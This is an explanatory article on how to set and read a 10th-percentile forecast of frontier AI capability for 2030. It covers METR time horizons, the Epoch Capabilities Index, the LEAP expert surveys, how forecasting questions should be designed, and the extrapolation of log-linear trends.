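# Forecasting the 10th-percentile capability of AI systems in 2030

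## What a 10th-percentile capability forecast says

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to predict, in numbers, what AI systems will be able to do at a given date. Forecasters draw on test results, trends in AI computing power and spending, and the judgement of people who follow the field closely. Some forecasters give a single figure, while others give a range of outcomes with probabilities. A 10th-percentile forecast is one point in such a range. For 2030, it is the level of performance that the forecaster thinks AI has a 90% chance of reaching or exceeding by the end of that year.

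The forecast normally concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. It requires a way to measure capability, often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers so that testers can compare systems.

### Distributions and quantiles

A probability distribution divides 100% of a forecaster's belief among the possible outcomes. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts the best score that any AI system will have achieved on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2030. She puts 10% on a score below 60, 15% on 60 to 75, 25% on 75 to 85, 35% on 85 to 95, and the remaining 15% on anything higher. Adding these up from the lowest range gives a 10% chance of a score below 60, 25% below 75, 50% below 85, and 85% below 95.

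Each of those cut-offs is a quantile, the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies. Her 10% quantile, or 10th percentile, is 60, and her 50% quantile, or median, is 85. The lower tail consists of the unlikely low outcomes, here scores under 60, and the upper tail consists of the unlikely high ones, here scores above 95. If F(x) is the probability that the outcome is at most x, the quantile function Q is the inverse of F, so Q(p) is the x for which F(x) = p. The 10th-percentile forecast is Q(0.10).

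Published surveys already use lower quantiles, though usually less extreme ones than the 10th percentile. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's 50th-percentile forecast was 18%. The panel's 25th-percentile figure was 9%, which the paper interprets as a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Similarly, a 10th-percentile forecast is the value that the forecaster gives a 90% chance of being reached or exceeded, and it can't be higher than the same forecaster's 25th percentile.

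That panel, LEAP for short, is a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and how to combine their predictions. Murphy's team looked for the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and economists who work on technology. It recruited 339 experts. By the institute's count, they are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

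### Two measures of the frontier

Much of the forecasting for 2030 uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter because the system has to succeed more often.

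An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person eight hours, not to how long the system works, since an AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The horizon also does not cover all eight-hour work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which matters for a forecast to 2030.

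Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index because a benchmark no longer separates the best systems once they score close to 100%. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, linking them through AI models that have been tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics used for school examinations. Each model gets a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, all estimated together so that the predicted scores come close to the recorded ones. Good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's capability number most.

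Index values are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. Forecasting 170 therefore means predicting that the frontier will move as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 was beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's value can shift slightly when new results enter the fit, even if its own data have not changed.

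A 10th-percentile forecast applies to a single measure. If a forecaster gives one for the time horizon and another for the Epoch index, there is at most a 10% chance that both outcomes fall below their forecasts, and a 10% to 20% chance that at least one does, depending on how closely the two move together. So a list of 10th percentiles for several measures does not describe a future that has a 10% probability.

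### Common misreadings

A 10th-percentile forecast leaves a 10% chance that the outcome will fall below it, though readers tend to round the other 90% up to certainty. If the forecaster is calibrated, so that her stated probabilities match how often things happen, the outcome will fall below one in ten of these forecasts. The forecast also doesn't show how far below it the outcome might fall. In the invented benchmark case, the 10% below 60 could sit almost entirely at 58, or much of it at 30, without changing the forecast. Only a best-so-far measure, which records the highest result any system has achieved by a given date, has a nearly guaranteed minimum, because it can't fall below the result already achieved unless somebody rescores that result.

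The 10% is a share of the forecaster's probability over possible futures. Reading it as the weakest tenth of AI systems in use is another mistake. People will presumably still be running old and cheap models in 2030, but those models' scores don't affect a frontier forecast, because the forecaster considers only the best system in each future.

Confusing forecast percentiles with task percentiles is harder to avoid, because studies report task percentiles beside projections for 2030. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses workers' evaluations of AI output to estimate AI success rates of 67.0% for tasks at the 1st percentile of duration (about 6 minutes of human work), 56.6% at the median and 44.0% at the 99th percentile (about 5 days). It also projects that most text-based tasks will reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at a minimally sufficient quality. That range is a spread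 across tasks within one projected future rather than a forecaster's low and high estimates, so 88% is not a 10th-percentile forecast.

METR's results show how widely a single system's performance can vary across tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third and fails every time on another third. Its score on the worst tenth of those tasks is zero, and a forecast of that score would be about reliability. Whether a forecast for the frontier in 2030 is low or high, systems could excel at many tasks and still persistently fail at others.

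Survey charts also show percentiles taken across experts. Murphy and colleagues plot the 10th percentile of their experts' medians, and they warn that such lines are not confidence intervals. An expert on that line is among the most sceptical tenth of the panel, but she still thinks the outcome is as likely to fall below her median as above it, so her own 10th percentile would normally be even lower.

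### From a level to a date

Many forecasts are stated as dates. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, maintains a forecasting model of AI capabilities and is best known for its estimates of when AI will reach particular milestones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the common procedure as selecting an indicator, estimating its rate of change and solving for the date when it crosses a threshold. A measure of the best result so far cannot fall, so the probability that it reaches a threshold by a given date equals the probability that it is at or above that threshold on that date.

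Let M be the best result that any system has achieved by the end of 2030, and let T(c) be the date on which some system first reaches level c. If T(c) falls in 2030 or earlier, M is at least c, because the record keeps every past achievement. If T(c) falls later, or c never arrives, M is below c. The two events coincide, so they have the same probability:

P(M < c) = P(T(c) is after the end of 2030)

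The 10th-percentile capability is the level that AI has a 10% chance of being below at the end of 2030. That level therefore has a 90% chance of arriving by then. This argument fails for a measure that can go down. If the forecast concerned the best system on public sale, for example, a company could release a model in 2028 and withdraw it in 2029. The level would then have arrived in time but no longer be on sale at the end of 2030.

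The example below, again with invented probabilities, uses METR's 80% time horizon and assumes that by 2030 someone will have tasks long enough to measure it.

| 80% time horizon | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | Chance that the best result is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 98% | 2% |
| 8 hours | 94% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 86% | 14% |
| 40 hours | 68% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 38% | 62% |

The middle column comes from the forecaster's arrival dates, and the last column is 100% minus the middle one. Her 10th percentile is the time horizon at which the last column would be 10%, halfway between 6% and 14%. Time horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so it makes sense to interpolate in doublings. Half a doubling up from 8 hours is 8 × √2, or about 11 hours. The same procedure, applied to the same set of beliefs, puts her median at about 92 hours, eight times as long.

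Slower progress means lower capability and later arrival, so a low percentile of capability corresponds to a high percentile of arrival dates. The 10th-percentile capability level for 2030 has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of that year, so the end of 2030 is the 90th percentile of its arrival dates. A "10th-percentile date" is the early date by which a level has only a 10% chance of having arrived, so it describes fast progress.

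LEAP has asked its panel both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI model would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The expert answer implies a median 80% time horizon of eight hours at the end of 2030. The corresponding 10th percentile can't be higher than that. Barring a rescoring, it also can't be lower than about 3 hours, because in May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For the superforecasters, eight hours is the median at the end of 2028, so their median for 2030 must be at least that high. To find out whether eight hours is as low as their 10th percentile for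 2030, the survey would have to ask by what date they are 90% sure a model will reach it.

If a survey asks when an event will happen on the condition that it does happen, the probability of each date has to be multiplied by the probability of the event. The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the demanding sense of a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a tolerable cost. The median forecasts were an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. The unconditional chance by 2039 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, rather than 25%. The figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

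Converting a date forecast into a capability level also requires the scale to stay the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that new versions of benchmarks did not always preserve the old scale and that evaluation protocols changed. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. After a rescoring, it can turn out that no system has reached a level that one had officially reached before, and a date forecast made under the old scores no longer translates into a level under the new ones.

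### Who needs a low estimate

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, thinks governments need a range of possible outcomes. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sets out four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 still quickly do tasks that would take people hours, but they are not consistently reliable and need much human support. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes a slow scenario, "Slow Burn", in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* uses scenarios to find a course of action that works under a range of future conditions.

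A health service that plans staffing around the median forecast of AI capability for 2030 has, by that forecast, an even chance of getting less than it planned for. Trend projections and scenarios have a similar limit when they come without probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that AI systems will complete well-scoped software tasks of several days by 2030 if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, but it doesn't give the probability that they will. Hobbs and colleagues deliberately assign no probabilities to their OECD scenarios, so the one in which progress stalls might have a 3% chance or a 30% chance. A planner deciding how much to spend on insurance against slow progress would treat those two cases very differently.

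## Choosing what to forecast and writing the question

A 10th-percentile forecast for 2030 depends on a measurement more than four years away. The choice of measure matters especially at the low end, because a failed measurement tends to produce a low reading. If a measure records the best result so far and testers stop updating it in 2028, it stays at its 2028 level however much AI improves afterwards. As an invented example, a forecaster might see an 8% chance of this and a 4% chance that testing continues but progress is slow. Low outcomes then make up 12% of her distribution, and two-thirds of that 12% reflects the end of testing rather than the capability of AI.

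### Four kinds of target

The simplest target is a benchmark percentage. In LEAP's first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked panelists to forecast the highest accuracy any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. The panelists saw a baseline of 19%, the best result as of April 2025. The question covered only the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty, excluding Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI was then adding.

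A percentage score can't exceed 100, so a forecaster's quantiles crowd together as scores approach the top. If her median is 97% and her 10th percentile is 92%, a handful of faulty problems may account for the difference. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that the institute used in another LEAP question, had many such problems. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A low score on such a benchmark in 2030 could reflect faulty tests as much as weak systems.

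Benchmarks can also become too easy long before 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute soon wrote that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI declared even FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. A benchmark probably has to look far too hard today if it is still to separate low outcomes from middling ones in 2030.

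A time horizon has no maximum, but testers can run out of tasks long enough to measure it. In May 2026, METR could only put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". A result like that can still settle the low end of a forecast when it can't settle the rest. If a forecaster's 10th percentile is 11 hours and her median is 92 hours, a report of at least 16 hours shows that the outcome was above her 10th percentile, but not whether her median was too high. Even below 16 hours, though, METR's fitted curve gives only a rough 80% horizon if a system fails only a few of the available tasks.

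A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can remain usable if one of its benchmarks saturates or its owners withdraw it, because the others still link new systems to old ones. But if too few hard benchmarks remain, the index can't distinguish between systems that score close to 100% on everything, so the highest index value could barely rise while the frontier advances. The question also has to fix the scale by naming the index's two reference models and their values. Even then, a hospital manager could learn very little from an index value of 165 about what the system could do for her.

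In a scenario question, the writer describes several possible states of AI in 2030 and judges decide that year which description fits best, so nobody has to keep a benchmark running. But scenarios can become outdated too. If AI clearly passes the lowest description in 2027, forecasters will move most of their probability to the higher ones, and the lowest option will then provide little information about the lower tail. The lowest option also has no lower limit, so it groups somewhat slow progress with a stall, in which the frontier in 2030 is close to today's.

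### The floor and its exceptions

If a question asks for the best result achieved by the end of 2030, a forecaster should put no probability below the current record unless she expects a rescoring. If she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the record will be unchanged at the end of 2030, her 10th percentile is the current record. If she thinks the chance is less than 10%, her 10th percentile is above the record, and she has to estimate how far above.

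The floor can rise quickly, even while a survey is open. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a LEAP survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts of the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the floor slightly above the public's median with more than seven months of the year left. A low-end question should therefore state the floor and its date, and the organisers should let forecasters revise their answers when it rises.

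Rescoring can lower the floor. METR's March 2026 correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, enough to turn 10 hours into 8, a drop of about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with several years of growth, but a 10th-percentile forecast may lie close enough to the floor for such a cut to cause a breach without any change in AI. One safeguard is to tie forecasts to the system that held the record when the question opened. If rescoring cut that system's horizon by 15%, the organisers would lower every forecast by 15% too. This adjustment is approximate, because a correction may not change all systems by the same proportion.

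Corrected problem sets are harder to handle. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. Such a correction can raise a model's score if the old version marked correct answers wrong, or lower it if the model had solved the removed problems. Murphy and colleagues had written a rule for such changes. If anyone alters the problems beyond adding Tier 4, the institute will commission a test of frontier models on the benchmark as it stood in April 2025. If that is impossible, it will settle the question with at least three experts from outside the panel.

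The June correction appears to trigger that rule. Taken literally, the rule would require testing the best systems of 2030 on problems with known errors. This would keep the scale the same, but a low score would be hard to interpret. It would make more sense to compare the old record-holder and the new systems on the corrected problems. The LEAP rules also let the institute adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that contaminated training data substantially raised it, so a record may later stop counting.

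Unreleased models cause the opposite problem, because the recorded floor is then lower than what AI can already do. If companies kept more of their best systems private before 2030, recorded capabilities could stay flat while actual capabilities improved. A forecaster who expects this has to put more probability on low recorded outcomes, even if she is confident about the technology.

### Which systems should count

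For a question about what AI can do, an unreleased system should count if an independent tester has run it and published the result. Keeping a system private doesn't make it less capable, and if only released products counted, a company's decision to delay a launch could cause a breach. A rule that counted only finished products could even exclude the Claude Mythos Preview result, which came from an early version of the model. A developer's own announcement should not be enough, because outsiders could not check it. Requiring an independent test leaves out systems that no outsider has tested, so the forecaster has to allow for them in her lower tail.

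Restricted systems, which a developer offers only to selected customers, should count for the same reason. A health service planning its staffing needs a different question, since it can't use a system that nobody will sell to it. Its question could require a commercially available system, as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question does. But if the question concerns products on sale at the end of 2030, the floor no longer applies, because companies can withdraw products.

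Very costly systems are the most difficult case. Without a cost limit, a developer could set a record by spending far more on one task than any customer would pay, but a tight limit could make the outcome low because computing is expensive, even if the systems are very capable. LEAP's AGI question allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Its question on the pace of progress limits the computing cost to the salary of a human professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Read literally, this gives an AI system that does eight hours of human work in one hour a budget of only one hour's salary. A limit per task avoids that problem. For a low-end question, five times the human cost seems reasonable because it excludes extravagant runs without making the price of computing a major source of low outcomes.

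### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's question on the pace of progress looks like the natural place to find experts' views of the lower tail, since its lowest option is "slow progress". In that scenario, AI can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's release. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional human guidance.

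In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. All three scenarios describe what AI can do at reasonable cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it.

Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, leaving about half for moderate progress. They summarised the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels. Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Respondents had no option for a world with little or no progress, and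 she argued that the lowest description could anchor their answers by raising their idea of what counts as slow progress. She pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied in a personal capacity that respondents had to choose the scenario "best matching" reality, so the slow option also covered anything slower. The author added that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. He conceded that the question could have included an option for progress that fell short of all three descriptions.

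The "best matching" rule addresses the complaint that low outcomes fit none of the options, but not the complaint about anchoring. The institute could test for anchoring only by giving different respondents different versions of the question. Bouchard cited a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2047 when the question concerned "tasks" and 2116 when it concerned "occupations". The two questions differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to make untested wording a real concern.

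People also disagreed about what the slow scenario meant. According to the report's author, some thought AI had already achieved it. Bouchard later put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well below 0.1%. That seems too low for the software capabilities, given METR's 2026 results, although METR's self-contained tasks are easier to specify than many freelance jobs. It is easier to defend for the full set of capabilities, which includes robotics. If software is far ahead of the slow scenario in 2030 and household robots are behind it, the judges will have to decide which matters more.

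### A share of votes is not a probability

Bouchard also objected that a predicted share of panelists is not the probability of a scenario. The question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Similarly, someone who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win the election.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), a writer known as titotal showed how the probability of rapid progress can differ from the probability that a panel chooses "rapid". Suppose a respondent believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The respondent also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

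Predicting the share of votes is a different task, and the best answer depends on how the organisers score errors. In a panel of 57, for example, about 49 people might choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and about 11 if it were not. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two cases weighted by their probabilities, which is about 20 people, or 35% of the panel. If they penalise the absolute size of the error, the best answer is the median, 11 people or about 20%. The same belief can thus lead to answers of 20%, 35% or 36%, none of which is 23%. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misunderstood the question.

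The same arithmetic applies to the slow scenario. Let p be the respondent's probability of slow progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "slow" if progress were slow, and b the share who would choose it otherwise. The expected share of votes is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Setting this equal to LEAP's 28% gives p = (0.28 − b) / (a − b). If the panel is nearly always right, with a at 95% and b at 5%, p is about 26%. If panelists often disagree, with a at 60% and b at 25%, p is about 9%. These values of a and b are invented, but they show that the probability could be above or below 10% when 28% of the votes go to an outcome.

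The institute defended its approach by saying that it wants to score its panelists' accuracy, and that it can count votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario happened. Ezra Karger, a LEAP author, also argued that a stubborn expert who will call any outcome rapid can still usefully predict what his peers will say. He thought the problem had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on many other questions. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18 but replied that you can't tell a respondent's view of AI from his view of the panel using a single answer.

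The institute then changed its report, which had given the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. This corrected the description, but it is still unclear which question each respondent had in mind. Instead, titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and asking separately how the panel would vote, so that the institute could later score the forecasts of the vote.

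In a later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they presented the same three scenarios to economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. The average probability of the slow scenario was 38.6% among economists and 45.0% among superforecasters. Both are well above LEAP's 28%, but the wording may not be the reason, because the respondents were different people and had seen LEAP's preliminary averages. They were also still predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose.

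The later figures are more useful than LEAP's for the lower tail. Karger and colleagues found that three quarters of the AI professionals gave the slow scenario at least 16.5%. If the scenarios can be ranked from low to high, the 10th percentile of each of those people falls in the slow option, below the level at which a panel would start to prefer "moderate". The answers do not show whether it is near the slow description itself or close to a stall. A further option for "little or no advance on 2025" would have separated those cases, and a numerical question could locate the 10th percentile directly.

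### A model question for the end of 2030

The question below uses METR's 80% time horizon. A percentage score would probably saturate by 2030, and an index value would be hard for most readers to interpret. An 80% success rate is closer than 50% to what an employer would want, and METR's 50% horizon has already reached the limit of what its current tasks can measure.

> What is the longest 80% time horizon that any eligible AI system will have achieved by 31 December 2030? Give the task length that you think the result has a 10% chance of falling below.

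| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | METR's published estimate, in hours of skilled-human working time. If METR reports only "at least" a certain length, every forecast up to that length counts as reached. |
| Success rate | 80% |
| Eligible systems | Any system that METR or another independent tester has run without human help during the tasks, including unreleased and restricted systems. |
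| Cost limit | On average, an attempt costs no more than five times what a skilled human would earn for the same task. If nobody publishes the cost, the system counts unless there is good evidence that it exceeds the limit. |
| Date | The developer has built the system by 31 December 2030, and the tester publishes the result by 30 June 2031. |
| Rescoring | If METR changes its tasks or scoring, the organisers multiply each forecast by the proportional change in the horizon of the system that held the record when the question opened. |
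| Fallback | If METR publishes no new frontier results during 2030, the organisers commission another tester to run the best systems it can obtain on newly timed tasks. If that fails, three outside experts estimate the result. If they can't, the organisers cancel the question. |
| Condition | None. Forecasts include the chance of war, recession, legal restrictions or a pause in development. |

The question has no condition because a condition such as "if progress continues normally" would exclude some of the low outcomes that the 10th percentile should cover. The six months after the end of 2030 give testers time to measure systems that developers finished late in the year.

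Suppose a forecaster answers 11 hours. If METR reports "at least 16 hours", the result is above her forecast. If METR stops testing in 2028 with a record of 9 hours, the organisers use the fallback instead of recording a breach. If a developer announces a 40-hour system in 2030 but no outsider tests it, and the best published result is 10 hours, the organisers record a breach because the question requires independent evidence. A forecaster who thinks such secrecy likely should therefore answer with less than 11 hours.

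## Extrapolating the trend and finding its lower edge

A forecaster can draw a line through the records of past years and extend it to the end of 2030. The line gives a central estimate, assuming growth continues as before. The lower edge of the scatter around the line, which outcomes would fall below one time in ten, is a starting point for a 10th percentile. It is usually too high, because it leaves out the chance that growth slows.

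### Fitting the line

Time horizons have grown by doubling, so the line should go through their logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, each step of one unit is one doubling. If h is the horizon in minutes and t the release date in years, the line is

log₂ h = a + b × t

where b is the number of doublings a year and 365 / b is the doubling time in days.

Six systems are enough to show the steps. Their 50% horizons come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), in which METR retested 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-5's horizon on this set is 3 hours and 34 minutes, up from 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old one.

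| System | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | log₂ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 5.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 8.3 |

Ordinary least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. We find b by multiplying each system's difference from the average date by its difference from the average logarithm, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared date differences. Here b is 2.67 doublings a year, a doubling time of 137 days. The line passes through the average date, late October 2024, at the average logarithm, 5.42. The end of 2030 is 6.17 years later, so the line reaches 5.42 + 2.67 × 6.17, or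 about 21.9. This corresponds to roughly 65,000 hours, or 32 years of full-time work by one person at 2,000 hours a year.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same method to METR's 80% horizons from February 2019 to November 2025, and also projects them to the end of 2030. It fits the line only to the ten models with "gpt" in their names. These include several models that never held the record and exclude the Claude models and o3, so the result describes one company's releases better than it describes the frontier.

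### The line and the next outcome

Six points don't determine a line exactly. A confidence interval shows how far the line itself might be off, and a prediction interval shows where a new system might fall. The second is wider because individual systems scatter around even a perfectly known line. The standard errors are

for the line: s × √(1/n + d²/S)

for a new system: s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here n is the number of systems, d is the number of years between the forecast date and the systems' average date, S is the sum of the squared differences between each system's date and that average, and s is the typical distance of the points from the line. In the example, n is 6, S is 5.67 and s is 0.66 doublings. With six points and two estimated quantities, the slope and intercept, the lower 10% edge lies 1.53 standard errors below the line.

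At the end of 2026, this puts the lower edge 1.0 doubling below the trend line with the confidence interval and 1.4 doublings below with the prediction interval. At the end of 2030, the distances are 2.7 and 2.8 doublings, which give about 10,000 and 9,000 hours. The two edges nearly coincide by then because a small error in the slope, carried forward six years, adds more uncertainty than the scatter of individual systems. The prediction interval is still the right one because the question is about an outcome.

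Neither interval accounts for a change in the trend. Both use only data from existing systems and assume that a and b stay the same until 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects that slower growth in computing power would delay one-month tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and estimating s more carefully would not reveal such a delay. The formulas also treat the systems' errors as independent, but METR gives every system the same tasks. If the longest tasks are easier than their recorded times suggest, the estimated horizons of all recent systems are too high.

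This explains the gap between 9,000 hours and the 11 hours that the invented forecaster gave for the 80% horizon. Going from the May 2026 record of 3 hours and 6 minutes to 11 hours takes fewer than two doublings in more than four years. Scatter around the trend line would almost never produce a result that low, so she must believe there is at least a 10% chance that growth will nearly stop or that testers will fail to record it.

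### How the choice of period moves the estimate

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on where the data begin. The table applies three of METR's doubling times to the same 80% record, counting from 8 May 2026. These doubling times are for 50% horizons, but METR finds that the 80% trend is very similar.

| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Projected 80% horizon |
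|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 8.6 | 1,200 hours (7 months of full-time work) |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 13.0 | 25,000 hours (12 years) |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 19.2 | 1.8 million hours (900 years) |

The statistical intervals don't cover these differences. For the data since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. Even the slow end, 161 days, projects to about 4,600 hours, almost four times the central estimate from the data since 2019. A forecaster who uses that slow end as her low estimate therefore excludes the central estimate from the longest record available, probably without meaning to.

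The series since 2019 covers several phases of AI development, including slower ones, so it is a better guide to what a typical four or five years might bring. But its earliest points come from models such as GPT-2, which METR tested only on the old tasks. The series since 2024 reflects current methods, but it covers only about two years. For a low estimate, the pace since 2019 seems the more sensible starting point, because the forecaster needs a rate to which AI progress could plausibly slow.

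The newest evidence complicates this choice. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. With public models alone, the record can be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. A jump would raise a 2030 estimate much less than lasting acceleration would, because it raises the floor without changing the slope.

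The choice of tasks also changes the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the slope.

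### Measurements near the limit

The horizons are much less certain than their rate of growth. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks included and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. A handful of research-engineering tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. Using other reasonable success curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

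These errors are minor for the central projection. A factor-of-two error in the horizon equals one doubling, or about four months of progress at the pace since 2023. The errors matter far more for a forecast whose 10th percentile is only one or two doublings above the floor.

Results above 16 hours need different treatment. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a lower bound. Entering it in the regression as exactly 16 hours would flatten the line, and leaving it out would discard the strongest system. A censored regression avoids both problems by using only the information that the true value is 16 hours or more.

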